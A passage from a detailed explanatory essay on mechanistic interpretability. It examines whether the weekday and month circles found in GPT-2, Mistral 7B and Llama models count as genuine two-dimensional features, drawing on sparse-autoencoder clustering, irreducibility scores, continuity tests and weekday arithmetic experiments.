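Olah's definition, however, excludes some of the best-known one-dimensional features, such as latitude. Prieto and colleagues call these features value-coding, because the number along the direction is the value of some quantity rather than the strength of the feature. Denver, for example, lies at about 40 degrees north, and doubling that latitude gives a different place, in the Arctic. They regard such features, including the cosine of an angle, as a possible exception to mathematical linearity. Scaling a cosine gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number outside the range a cosine can take.

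For the weekday ring, the difficulty depends on how the ring is divided. Scaling the cosine and sine together moves the point along its ray and leaves the day unchanged. Scaling the cosine alone changes the angle and may change the day. The ring can always be split algebraically into a cosine feature and a sine feature, but the ring as a whole represents intensity by scaling and those two parts do not. By Olah's standard, this is a reason to prefer one two-dimensional feature to that pair of one-dimensional ones, though seven separate directions, one for each day, would also meet the standard.

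The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, so that the length of the vector encodes the position. It lists both this and the weekday circle as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Under Olah's definition, only the concentric layers are a counterexample, because only they are nonlinear in his sense.

Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They had called the first version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and had defined the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that all representations are one-dimensional lines. They later changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear" and added a footnote recognising that "linear" and "one-dimensional" are separate claims. After that, they differed little from Olah in substance. Their multidimensional hypothesis treats an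 activation as a sum of features, so it includes composition as addition. It does not include intensity as scaling, because their definition lets a feature be any cloud of points, and in that respect Olah's requirements are stricter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion, that curved representations are a problem for dictionaries of single directions but do not refute superposition.

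### Superposition leaves out the order of the days

Mendel's objection, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (June 2024), applies even if every feature adds and scales as Olah requires. It starts from a test of whether someone understands an activation space, which is whether another person could use their description alone to build a space that does the same job. Someone relying on an SAE might list 100 million features, explain each in a few words, and add that every activation is a weighted sum of the vectors for the features that apply. Their description would allow any arrangement of the vectors that keeps them nearly perpendicular.

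Existing SAEs cannot provide even this, because their reconstructions contain errors and many latents have no precise description. Mendel argues that even if researchers solved these problems, the description would still be inadequate because the placement of the vectors matters. Someone with only the list might put the seven weekday vectors around a ring in any of 360 possible orders. Every label would be correct and each vector would be active on the right words, but only one order follows the calendar. If a later layer finds the day two days after Monday by rotating the circle two sevenths of a turn, it would give wrong answers with nearly all of these orders.

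The SAE's decoder matrix would supply the missing information, since it contains every vector. Mendel regards providing it as cheating. A copy of the language model's weights would also let someone rebuild the space, and nobody would accept that as an explanation of how the model works.

Multidimensional features seem to solve this problem. If the list had a single entry for the day of the week, described as a position on a circle in calendar order, the order would be part of the description. But Mendel thinks it more natural to assume that such structure is everywhere than to accept "superposition plus an occasional circle". Part of the evidence is that UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, show groupings of latents that people can explore for hours. The plots should be a random mess if the labels captured everything important about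 the latents. Feature splitting also supports Mendel's view. This evidence is weaker than the weekday ring because it shows that latents with similar meanings lie near each other, which a fairly simple addition to the theory could explain, whereas the ring has a specific order that matches the calendar.

Mendel considers several ways the theory might develop. There may be no general account, in which case researchers will have to explain each structure, such as a circle or a tetrahedron, separately. They might instead find a general theory of how feature vectors are arranged and add it to superposition. Anthropic's idea of a tree in which broad features branch into narrower ones is a start, but Mendel doubts that a tree could explain a circle. Finally, Mendel gives a substantial probability to a new theory replacing superposition altogether.

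To show how that could be, Mendel imagines a space with a point for every sentence on the internet, where the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie close to sentences about other boats and other blue things, so the points would form overlapping clusters. If training an SAE is something like clustering, an SAE would do well on this space and find latents for "blue" and "boat". But the clusters would be a consequence of how the space is organised, not what it is built from. In that case, the success of SAEs on language models would not show that the models compute with the directions SAEs find. Mendel goes further here than Engels and Olah, who both keep the idea that an activation is a sum of features.

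Mendel anticipated the obvious reply that a more sophisticated description could include the correlations between features and treat every other detail of the arrangement as random. This is mathematically enough, because the inner products between all pairs of vectors determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation or reflection of the entire space. For example, a table of similarities between the weekday vectors would show that Tuesday's nearest neighbours are Monday and Wednesday, and the order of the ring would follow.

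Scherlis, in a later review that endorsed the rest of Mendel's post, objected that this concession is "giving the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves. A rough count supports the objection. The GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 latents, which make about 302 million pairs, while its decoder matrix contains only about 19 million numbers. Anyone who doesn't accept the matrix as an explanation has no reason to accept the larger table of correlations. For the superposition hypothesis to add its own explanation of where features are placed, it would have to be more selective about what matters in the correlations. One version might be that only the total interference on each feature matters, regardless of which other features cause it. Under that version, any order of the days around an evenly spaced ring would work equally well.

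The reply is stronger if "correlations" refers to how often words occur together in text, rather than to the angles between vectors, because the order would then follow from a simple fact about the data. Prieto and colleagues argue for something like this. They propose that interference between features that often occur together can help a network reconstruct them, which would favor placing January beside February. Superposition could then explain the order of the months, provided we drop the assumptions that features are unrelated and that interference only does harm. Scherlis knew of no improved theory that resolved the tension. Prieto and colleagues' account is a candidate for rings that mirror patterns of co-occurrence, but they tested it on small networks and say that their setting does not capture the full richness of a language model.

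Mendel's argument also depends on the model making some use of the placement. The days do lie in order around a ring in GPT-2, but Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday sums correctly, and guessing among the seven days would get about 7 right. If GPT-2 uses the ordered ring at all, it uses it for something other than these sums.

### Where the readings part

How Engels and colleagues found the circles matters especially to Mendel's case. If they could notice only shapes that a person recognises in a flat plot, the small number of circles is weak evidence about how much other structure exists. The claim that the one-dimensional picture is false depends more on whether the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven directions that happen to lie in a ring. Olah suggested that a continuous passage from one day to the next would be evidence for a single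 feature.

Whether models use the circle matters for all of these views. If no later layer uses it, the circle is not a unit of computation, and omitting it from a list of latents is not a serious problem. The circle's origin matters too. A ring that only reflects which words occur together does not require a two-dimensional feature, although a model might still learn to compute with such a ring. How common curved representations are also matters. If they are limited to a few cyclic words, researchers can treat them as exceptions and keep their dictionaries of directions. If they are common, an SAE may be splitting much of what a model represents into pieces, and researchers will need a way to put the pieces back together.

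## Whether the discovery was unsupervised

Engels and colleagues called the circles "auto-discovered features" in the first version of their paper, and Engels later described the method as "an unsupervised, SAE-based methodology". On their poster for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that they use SAEs "to automatically find multi-d features", but also that "our manually identified clusters score highly". Both statements are true because they refer to different steps of the search. In machine learning, "unsupervised" means that an algorithm learns from data without labels giving the right answers. A search can meet that definition and still depend on what people chose to look at and could recognise.

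### Where people made choices

Expectations about rings could have had little influence on the SAEs' training. Engels and colleagues used Bloom's published GPT-2 SAE, which they could not have tuned to produce any particular shape, and they trained their own Mistral SAEs only to reconstruct activations from a few latents at a time.

Clustering used no labels either, but people chose the method partly by looking at its results, so human judgement shaped it before the final inspection. Eric Michaud, a co-author, said in a reply to Mendel that the team preferred cosine similarity to Jaccard similarity, which is based on how often latents are active together, because cosine similarity gave more interesting clusters.

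The choice of similarity measure cannot have put the days in order, because it only determines which latents share a cluster, and training had already fixed each latent's direction. But it did affect which structures the clustering could find. For example, if an SAE had represented a ring with only two latents, cosine similarity would probably have put them in different clusters.

Rebuilding the activations from each cluster was mechanical, but the researchers then had to choose which clusters to plot. For GPT-2 they plotted 500 of the 1,000. According to Michaud, these were the clusters whose latents had the highest average cosine similarity to one another. This rule needs no labels, but it favours cones over flat rings. Ten latents evenly spaced around a flat ring have an average similarity of −0.11, because latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Their cluster would rank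 near the bottom and would not have been plotted. If the ten latents also have a large part in common, they lie on a cone and their average similarity is much higher. It is 0.62 when the shared part is 1.4 times the radius of the ring. The 500 unplotted clusters may therefore include some flat rings.

The published procedure differs in its last step from the search that found the rings. In the pseudocode in the final version of the paper, the program tests each cluster's PCA projections for irreducibility and returns those that pass, without human involvement. In the actual search, people looked at plots of the first four principal components and picked out the rings by eye. The first version of the paper mentioned both options, but Engels and colleagues reported automatic scores only for artificial data.

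Labels also came in informally at this stage. The plots were interactive, and hovering over a point showed the token and some of the text around it. A viewer who reads "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along an arc recognises the order at once. An equally neat ring of the same seven words, in an order that meant nothing to the viewer, would have been much easier to pass over. Judging the plot therefore depended on knowledge of the calendar that the algorithm did not need.

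### What the inspection found

The researchers found three clear rings among about 500 GPT-2 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 layer 8 clusters and found two. Michaud recalled that this meant looking at thousands of panels of plots, and that most clusters did not seem obviously interesting.

The Mistral search was less open-ended than the GPT-2 one. Engels and colleagues write that they "re-discover" the days and months in Mistral, so they presumably already knew what a weekday ring looked like. The Mistral search is therefore a good test of whether the rings recur in another model, but a weaker test of whether people would notice an unfamiliar shape.

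Michaud also listed twelve GPT-2 clusters that might have interesting structure, only three of which were rings. In one cluster of numbers, a principal component followed the numbers' value. Another cluster contained the dashes in ranges such as "10-20", ordered by the first number. Others seemed to separate "left" from "right", "up" from "down", "long" from "short", and Republicans from Democrats. The people inspecting the plots therefore noticed structures other than circles. Still, every structure on the list is an order or a contrast that an English speaker already knows, as expected when people recognize structures by reading the tokens.

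Engels and colleagues said they could not tell whether the yield was low because the models contain few interpretable multidimensional features or because the clustering missed them. Michaud added that larger models or larger SAEs might have produced more of these features, and that some geometry may not be obvious in a PCA plot.

### Ranking the rings automatically

In the final version of the paper, Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters automatically to see where the rings they had already picked by hand would rank. The score is the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The separability index measures how much one part of a cloud of points reveals about the rest, however one rotates the cloud before dividing it. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band across the cloud. A cloud with a high score is hard to split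 into independent parts and does not bunch up along a line or at a point, as a mixture of simpler features would.

The weekday cluster came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Under another scoring rule, they came 8th, 105th and 12th.

| Cluster | Rank out of 1,000 | Rank under the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 9 | 8 |
| Months of the year | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the twentieth century | 15 | 12 |

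These ranks are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the score were unrelated to whether a cluster looks like a ring, all three clusters would rank in the top 28 about once in 50,000 attempts. Under the other rule, all three would rank in the top 105 about once in 900. The scores use no labels or knowledge of the calendar, so they are independent evidence that the three clusters are unusual among the 1,000.

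Someone who started at the top of the ranking would have found all three rings within 28 clusters, instead of searching through 500. With the other rule, it would have taken 105.

But people had already found the rings before the clusters were ranked, so the ranking did not discover them. The score also doesn't specifically detect circles. Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays, and none of them was among the rings that the researchers had reported. One of the top clusters involved the word "such" and another the letter "B". The score shortened the list, but a person still had to interpret each cluster. Engels and colleagues plotted the eleven highest-ranked clusters and looked for patterns in the current and next tokens.

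The researchers also knew about circles when they designed the score. They had tested it on artificial distributions, and circles were their example of a structure that ought to count as irreducible. The months cluster also fell from 28th to 105th without any change in the cluster itself, and Engels and colleagues describe the product as just one of many possible ways to turn two measurements into a ranking. A stricter test would fix the rule in advance, apply it to a model that nobody had inspected, and count how many of the top clusters had a structure people could interpret.

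### The streetlight objection

Mendel suspected a streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to see. A ring lies in two dimensions, so a flat plot can show all of it. Interpretability researchers also knew from Neel Nanda's work that small networks do modular addition on a circle, so they were "primed to spot this kind of thing".

This was especially true of the team that found the weekday ring. Michaud and another co-author, Max Tegmark, had worked on the 2022 study by Ziming Liu and colleagues that found circles in networks trained on modular addition. Engels and colleagues modelled their artificial data on those circles, and used circles as the example of a known structure to look for in their instructions for inspecting plots by eye.

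Mendel thought the rings were real. Twelve months are very unlikely to fall into calendar order by chance, whatever the viewer was hoping to see. Mendel worried about what the researchers might have missed, and concluded that the two circles were probably "the rule not the exception".

One commenter replied that it was no surprise to keep finding circles, because a circle is the natural representation of cyclic addition and would turn up whether or not anyone was looking. The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Suppose a model gets from each day to the next by applying the same linear map R to the day's vector. Seven steps must lead back to the starting day, so on the space that the days span,

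R⁷ = I

where I is the map that changes nothing. Over the real numbers, a map with this property can only do two things. It leaves some directions alone, and it rotates some planes by one, two or three sevenths of a turn, in one direction or the other. The directions it leaves alone cannot distinguish the days. Whatever does distinguish them must therefore lie on a circle, or on an ellipse if the map also stretches the plane.

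The argument explains why different researchers studying different networks would keep finding circles, but not why the days appear in calendar order. If each successive day is two sevenths of a turn further around the ring, the order is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. This ring works just as well for adding days, but a person looking for the calendar might not notice it. So even if cyclic addition makes circles inevitable, people's expectations could still affect which circles they find.

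The argument also assumes that the model needs to add days. GPT-2 has the weekday ring but does little better than chance on weekday sums, and the years of the twentieth century do not form a cycle.

A simpler reply is that nobody set the method to look for weekdays. Hoping to see circles could not have put the latents for different days in the same cluster, or made "weekend" appear between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the researchers projected their expectations onto the data, but it does not address the worry about missed structure. Even if the method is free to return anything, its users may recognise only some of what it returns.

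Some shapes would be almost impossible to recognise in these plots. For example, if points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in four dimensions, every two-dimensional projection of them is an evenly filled disc. A person looking through the plots would see no sign that the points follow an exact rule.

Later work gives Mendel some support. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of prompts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as age, temperature or colour, and ran PCA on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They found curved shapes for all of these, as well as the ring of weekdays. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle. The 2024 search found nothing like this, though it used different and mostly smaller models. But Bhalla and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that vary continuously,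 so their results do not show what share of all features is curved.

They also criticized the clustering step, arguing that similarity between decoder vectors "need not suffice to find manifolds". They recorded which latents are active on each input and fitted an Ising model to these records. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two are active together more often than expected by chance and negative if less often. The negative couplings may explain why this worked better than Jaccard similarity had for Michaud. When many latents tile a ring, those on opposite sides are never active together. Their Jaccard similarity is zero, but so is that of two rare, unrelated latents. An Ising model can tell the two cases apart, given enough data.

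With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered shapes they already knew from their prompts, as well as some new ones. They still consider searching through latents unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. But their results suggest that the number of rings found, two in Mistral and three in GPT-2, reflects the limits of one search as well as what the models contain.

### What the sparse autoencoder added

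Researchers can now find the weekday ring without an SAE. Engels and colleagues themselves ran PCA on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At many layers, though not all, the day tokens formed a circle in the first two components. Gupta and colleagues found the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL by averaging activations over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train".

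In each of these cases, however, a person chose the days of the week as inputs. PCA uses no labels, but it finds whatever varies most in the data, and the person who writes the prompts decides what that is. Gupta and colleagues, for example, varied both the day and the hour in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component then mostly followed the hour, and the weekday ring moved to the second and third. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees of a perfectly even ring.

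Each of the main weekday latents in GPT-2 is active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so the ring contributes very little to the total variation on ordinary text, and PCA would barely detect it. Making the ring visible requires selecting the right tokens and removing most of the other content from their activations. A researcher with weekday prompts selects the tokens by choosing the words, and removes the other content by keeping the sentences alike or averaging over them. The 2024 search used the cluster of latents for both steps.

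Engels and colleagues also tested the plane they had found by clustering on text that was not used in the search. When they projected Mistral's activations for the weekday sums onto it, the days again formed a clear circle.

The rings were found through training, clustering and reconstruction that used no labels, so "unsupervised" is accurate for those steps. This is a real achievement, because the weekday latents were grouped together without any list of weekdays. The inspection was not unsupervised, since people read the tokens and relied on what they knew about the calendar.

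The researchers were looking for multidimensional features and had circles in mind, but they had no hypothesis about which words would form them. This may not have mattered much for days and months, since anyone who knew about modular addition and wondered where a language model might use it could have thought of the calendar. The circle of years is better evidence of open-ended discovery. The researchers had no obvious reason to expect a circle in which 1900 follows 1999, and someone choosing prompts in advance would have been much less likely to test for one.

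PCA on a few dozen well-chosen prompts is enough to find the weekday ring without an SAE, and it takes far less compute and effort than training an SAE and looking through hundreds of plots. The SAE's advantage is that it suggests where to look, which helps most when nobody has a good guess. This was the case in a later study of how a model counts characters, where probing without latents stalled.

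## Whether the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature

The formula for activations allows the weekday circle to be either one feature or seven, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a multidimensional feature counts as a single feature. They based the rule on how the feature's values are distributed over the model's inputs.

### Reducible features

In their definition, a feature f gives a short list of numbers for each input on which it is active. A weekday feature, for example, would be active only on tokens for days and would give two numbers for each. Over a large sample of text, these pairs form a cloud of points in a plane. To look for simpler parts, one may rotate the cloud with a matrix R, shift it by a constant c, and divide the resulting coordinates into two groups, a and b:

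Rf + c = (a, b)

The feature is reducible if some rotation, shift and division makes it either separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise. The definition allows for rotation because there is no reason to expect a model's features to line up with any particular axes.

A feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example. A place name would activate both together, but if neither helps predict the other, there is little reason to call them one feature. Any normal distribution is separable too, however stretched or tilted, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

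A feature is a mixture if part of the cloud collapses onto a line or another flat set of lower dimension:

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

Here w is the share of the cloud that collapses, which must be more than zero, and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero for that share. The two parts must not overlap. The final version of the paper uses dog breeds as an example. Suppose each breed has its own axis. A token for "poodle" then has a positive number on the poodle axis and zeros on all the others, so the cloud is a bundle of separate lines. The cloud has as many dimensions as there are breeds, but each token uses at most one.

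Both conditions depend on what the text contains. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent in real text, because a place at 40 degrees north is likely to be in the United States, around the Mediterranean or in East Asia, and is hardly ever in the middle of the Atlantic. So the example works only approximately.

### Scoring how reducible a feature is

Because real data are noisy and limited, Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two scores. The separability index is

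S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, a measure in bits of how much a reveals about b. It is zero if they are independent. The minimum is over all rotations and all ways of dividing the coordinates, so a low score means that some choice of axes nearly separates the feature.

The researchers centred and rescaled the cloud of points, then rotated it by 1,000 different angles. At each angle, they laid a grid of 40 by 40 cells over the cloud and computed the mutual information from the number of points in each cell. They took the lowest of these results. On artificial data, they treated a minimum of 0.5 bits or more as a sign that the feature was probably not separable.

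The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, each pair of v and c defines the line where v·f + c = 0. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, scaled by the length of v. The index is therefore the largest share of points within a narrow band around some line, where ε sets the band's width. A high index means the feature is close to being a mixture.

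*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, illustrates this with a supposed two-dimensional feature that is really two perpendicular one-dimensional features. One is active on 60% of the tokens and the other on the remaining 40%. If v points along the less common feature, v·f is zero on 60% of the tokens, so the index is about 0.6.

Finding the best line is harder than finding the best angle, because the share of points in the band changes in jumps as the line moves. Engels and colleagues replaced the band's sharp edge with a gradual one and optimized v and c over 10,000 steps of gradient descent, sharpening the edge along the way. They then counted the points in the band using the original sharp edge.

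Clusters from sparse autoencoders usually extend over more than two dimensions, so according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, the researchers scored each one on four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5) and averaged the results. The weekday ring in GPT-2 lies in only one of these planes, so three of the four scores averaged for its cluster come from planes that show the ring only partly or not at all. Most GPT-2 clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, both of which make them look reducible. The weekday cluster looked less reducible than most, ranking 9th of 1,000 on the two scores combined.

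### The scores of an ideal ring

The following mixture index values for some simple shapes are calculated from the definition, not measured from a model.

| Shape | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 | Mixture index, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Round normal cloud | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Evenly filled circle | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Twelve equal points on a circle | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Seven equal points on a circle | 0.29 | 0.29 |
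| Seven perpendicular directions, one active at a time | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For a circle of radius 1 and ε = 0.1, a band through the centre covers less than 5% of the circumference. The best band lies at the edge, where the circle runs almost parallel to it, and covers an arc of about 79 degrees, or 22% of the circumference. For seven equally likely points at the corners of a heptagon, a line through any two contains 2/7 of the probability, or about 0.29, and a band this narrow is too narrow to include a third.

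As ε shrinks, the circle's score falls towards zero, but the heptagon's stays at 2/7. This is a problem for the strict definition, which counts the heptagon as a mixture because two of its seven points lie exactly on a line and together have positive probability. The same is true of any finite set of points. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited input length, so it can receive only a finite number of different inputs. Under the strict definition, therefore, no language model can have an irreducible multidimensional feature.

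The graded index avoids this by measuring how much of the cloud lies near one line. The heptagon scores far closer to a circle than to seven perpendicular directions, but it is unclear where to draw the boundary. In the first version of the paper, Engels and colleagues judged two artificial clouds with 36% and 26% of their points in the band to be likely mixtures, and two with 18% and 8% to be unlikely ones. By that standard, a perfect heptagon would count as a likely mixture. It would still score well below most of the GPT-2 clusters, so the index is more useful for comparing clusters than for deciding whether a single one is irreducible.

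Real activations also spread out around each corner. Suppose the points for each day scatter with a standard deviation of 0.11 times the ring's radius, which is about half the width of the band. A band through two days then contains only about two thirds of their points, and the index falls to about 0.2, slightly below that of a perfect circle. Random noise would lower the index as much as meaningful variation would, so a low mixture index doesn't show that the model uses the positions between the days.

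The heptagon passes the separability test more easily. Even with the best choice of axes, its two coordinates share 1.95 bits of information, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify one of seven days. Both tests are necessary because the normal cloud has the lowest mixture index in the table even though its coordinates are independent.

Neither score depends on the order of the days, so all 360 possible arrangements around the ring score the same. Seven unrelated one-dimensional features would also score the same if a network had packed them into one plane, as the toy network did with its pentagon, and only one was active at a time. The scores measure only how the points fill the plane, so they cannot rule out that the model has seven separate features for the days.

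### What lies between the days

Olah proposed continuity as a different kind of evidence in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. One could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features, but Olah thought it might be more natural to treat it as a single feature if it is continuous. For example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents time continuously. If the weekdays were seven unrelated labels, there would be no reason to expect a late hour to fall between two of them.

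The evidence would be fairly weak, though, because separate features could produce the same picture, as with "winter" between December and January. If midnight on Tuesday activated the Tuesday and Wednesday features at half strength each, their sum would lie at 90% of the ring's radius, which would be hard to distinguish from a point on the ring in a plot of noisy activations.

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their day and month circles were mostly discontinuous, with points clustered at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon. Their definition does not require continuity, but they noted that points between the corners would lower the mixture index further and make the circle seem more like a genuine feature of the model that represents time, a continuous quantity.

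They tested this with fourteen phrases, "very early on Monday", "very late on Monday" and so on through the week. The time comes before the day, so the activation on the day token can include information about it. They projected Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations on the day tokens onto the first two principal components of its activations for the days. The "very early" points lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" points closer to the next. Phrases such as "morning on Monday" and "evening on Monday" gave similar results. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, did not include this test, so they may have added it in response to Olah's suggestion.

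The shifts go in the direction expected if the ring is continuous, but the test has limits. Engels and colleagues reported the result as a plot and did not compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations may mostly reflect the model's prediction of the next word. The test also didn't establish whether the model treats a point between two days as a time between them.

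Gupta and colleagues addressed these gaps two years later, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Using sentences that varied both the hour and the day, they measured how far each of 22 hours moved the day's activation around the ring. As in the earlier test, early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But no shift was larger than 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, at 51 degrees per day, 11 in the evening should lie about 24 degrees past noon.

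Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, also shifted the days by similar amounts. The shifts in the "very early" and "very late" plot may therefore be only a side effect of putting different words in front of the day, rather than a representation of time. The model clearly does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring, where Gupta and colleagues found 99.8% of the variation between hours.

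They then changed the activations to test whether the model uses the ring to predict the hour. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the day's activation along the ring towards a neighbouring day, and the predicted hour hardly changed. When they moved the activation the same distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", the predicted hour shifted by one to two hours. So in this model, the position between two days on the ring does not act as a scale for the time of day.

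To check whether some other kind of context fills the gaps, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The activations formed seven clusters, and the spaces between them stayed largely empty. The researchers also replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. Changing the context moved all seven points as a group but did not rotate them around the ring.

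The model's response to artificial points in the gaps fits this picture. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. This pattern might have arisen because the names of the days are separate words, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words from the calculation. The pattern was also weaker when they moved the activation at layer 28, near the output. This is another reason for caution about the earlier test at layer 30 of Mistral, although the retest does not rule out a more continuous representation there.

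By Olah's criterion, then, the main evidence that the weekday ring is a single continuous feature is gone. This does not make the ring seven independent features, because a two-dimensional feature need not be continuous, although continuity would be good evidence for one. The "clock" algorithm for modular addition, for example, uses a circle on which the points between 3 and 4 represent nothing. If a language model added days in the same way, the calculation would depend on both coordinates of the ring even though it used only seven positions.

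### Defining features by interventions

Engels and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that their definitions are purely statistical, describing how activations are distributed but not what the model does with them. In an appendix, they set out an alternative based on interventions that starts with a set of prompts and a question about the model's output, such as which day gets the highest score.

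Let x and x′ be the activations for two of the prompts, M the rest of the model's computation, and h the answer one reads from its output. Let P be a projection, which keeps the part of an activation that lies in some subspace and removes everything else. The subspace is a "representation space" if, for every pair of prompts,

h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

The condition is met if replacing only the part of the first prompt's activation inside the subspace with the matching part from the second prompt always produces the second prompt's answer. The whole activation space trivially meets this condition, so the relevant subspace is the smallest one that does. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional.

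A model that reads the day from the angle on a ring would need both dimensions. With Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, so replacing only the cosine in a Tuesday prompt with the one from a Sunday prompt would leave the model's answer unchanged. For other pairs of days, replacing only one coordinate would move the point off the ring, often to the wrong angle.

Engels and colleagues also defined reducibility in these terms. A representation space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, that the model can process separately:

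h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

This means that running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same result as running it on both parts together. A calculation that multiplies a sine by a cosine, as adding angles does, would generally fail this test. For tasks that combine elements of a finite group, such as adding days modulo 7, the researchers link their definition to irreducible representations in group theory.

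This definition better addresses whether the circle is a unit of computation, because scatter around the corners of a heptagon would matter only if it changed the model's answer. However, the result depends on the task. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the ring, so a single direction pointing midway between them separates the weekend from the other five days. A model that only had to tell whether a day falls on a weekend could do so from that one coordinate. The same ring could then be two-dimensional for adding days and one-dimensional for recognising weekends. Different parts of one model might even use it in both ways, in which case both descriptions would be correct.

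The need to choose a task is also why Engels and colleagues did not use the intervention test as their main definition. They wanted to search for features without knowing in advance what those features represent. The statistical scores can rank 1,000 clusters whose meaning nobody knows, but the intervention test requires someone to first guess that a cluster is about days and write suitable questions.

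The condition is also strict, because the replacement must work for every pair of prompts while the rest of the activation stays unchanged. If the model stores a second copy of the day outside the ring, that copy would still encode the old day and could change the answer. In their interventions on weekday sums, Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use other subspaces in this way. They therefore replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, which is a less strict test than their alternative definition requires.

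## Whether models use the circle to do weekday arithmetic

Testing by intervention whether a model uses a circle requires a task where the circle could be useful. Engels and colleagues chose arithmetic on weekdays and months, which is addition modulo 7 and modulo 12. Small networks trained only on modular addition compute with circles, so a language model might do the same with its circles of days and months.

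### The Weekdays and Months tasks

The prompts in the Weekdays task have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the model has to supply the next word. Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days make 49 problems. The prompts in the Months task have the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months make 144 problems.

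A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers compared only the logits of the seven days or twelve months, and counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest. They tested GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
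| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does about as well as guessing on the arithmetic, so finding a ring in a model is no evidence that it can calculate with the ring. The two larger models answer enough problems correctly for an intervention to be informative.

These are 2024 results for small models of that time. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested three later models of similar size on the same tasks. On the months task, Llama 3.1 8B got 95% right, Mistral 7B v0.3 got 85%, and Qwen 2.5 7B got 70%. The older Llama and Mistral models had scored 99% and 87%.

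The wrong answers that Engels and colleagues listed follow different patterns in the two models. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. It also failed all seven questions about a duration of seven days, where the answer is the day named in the question. Near misses would be expected if the model placed its answer slightly wrongly on an ordered scale, but counting the starting day as day one would produce the same mistake. Llama's errors look less like near misses. It answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 wrong weekday answers, and it gave Tuesday for both one and two days from Thursday. This suggests a bias toward two particular words more than a misplaced point on a circle.

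Both models had only trivial accuracy on the same kind of sum in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". They may have been unfamiliar with the notation, but the result makes it unlikely that they use a general skill at modular addition for the calendar tasks.

### Writing another day into the activation

The researchers intervened on the token for the starting day, one layer at a time. They first collected that token's activations from all the prompts and found the top five principal components. A matrix W turns an activation x into its five coordinates, Wx.

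Next they fitted what they called a circular probe. This is a matrix P that turns the five coordinates into two, chosen by least squares so that PWx comes as close as possible to the day's place on a circle of radius 1:

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

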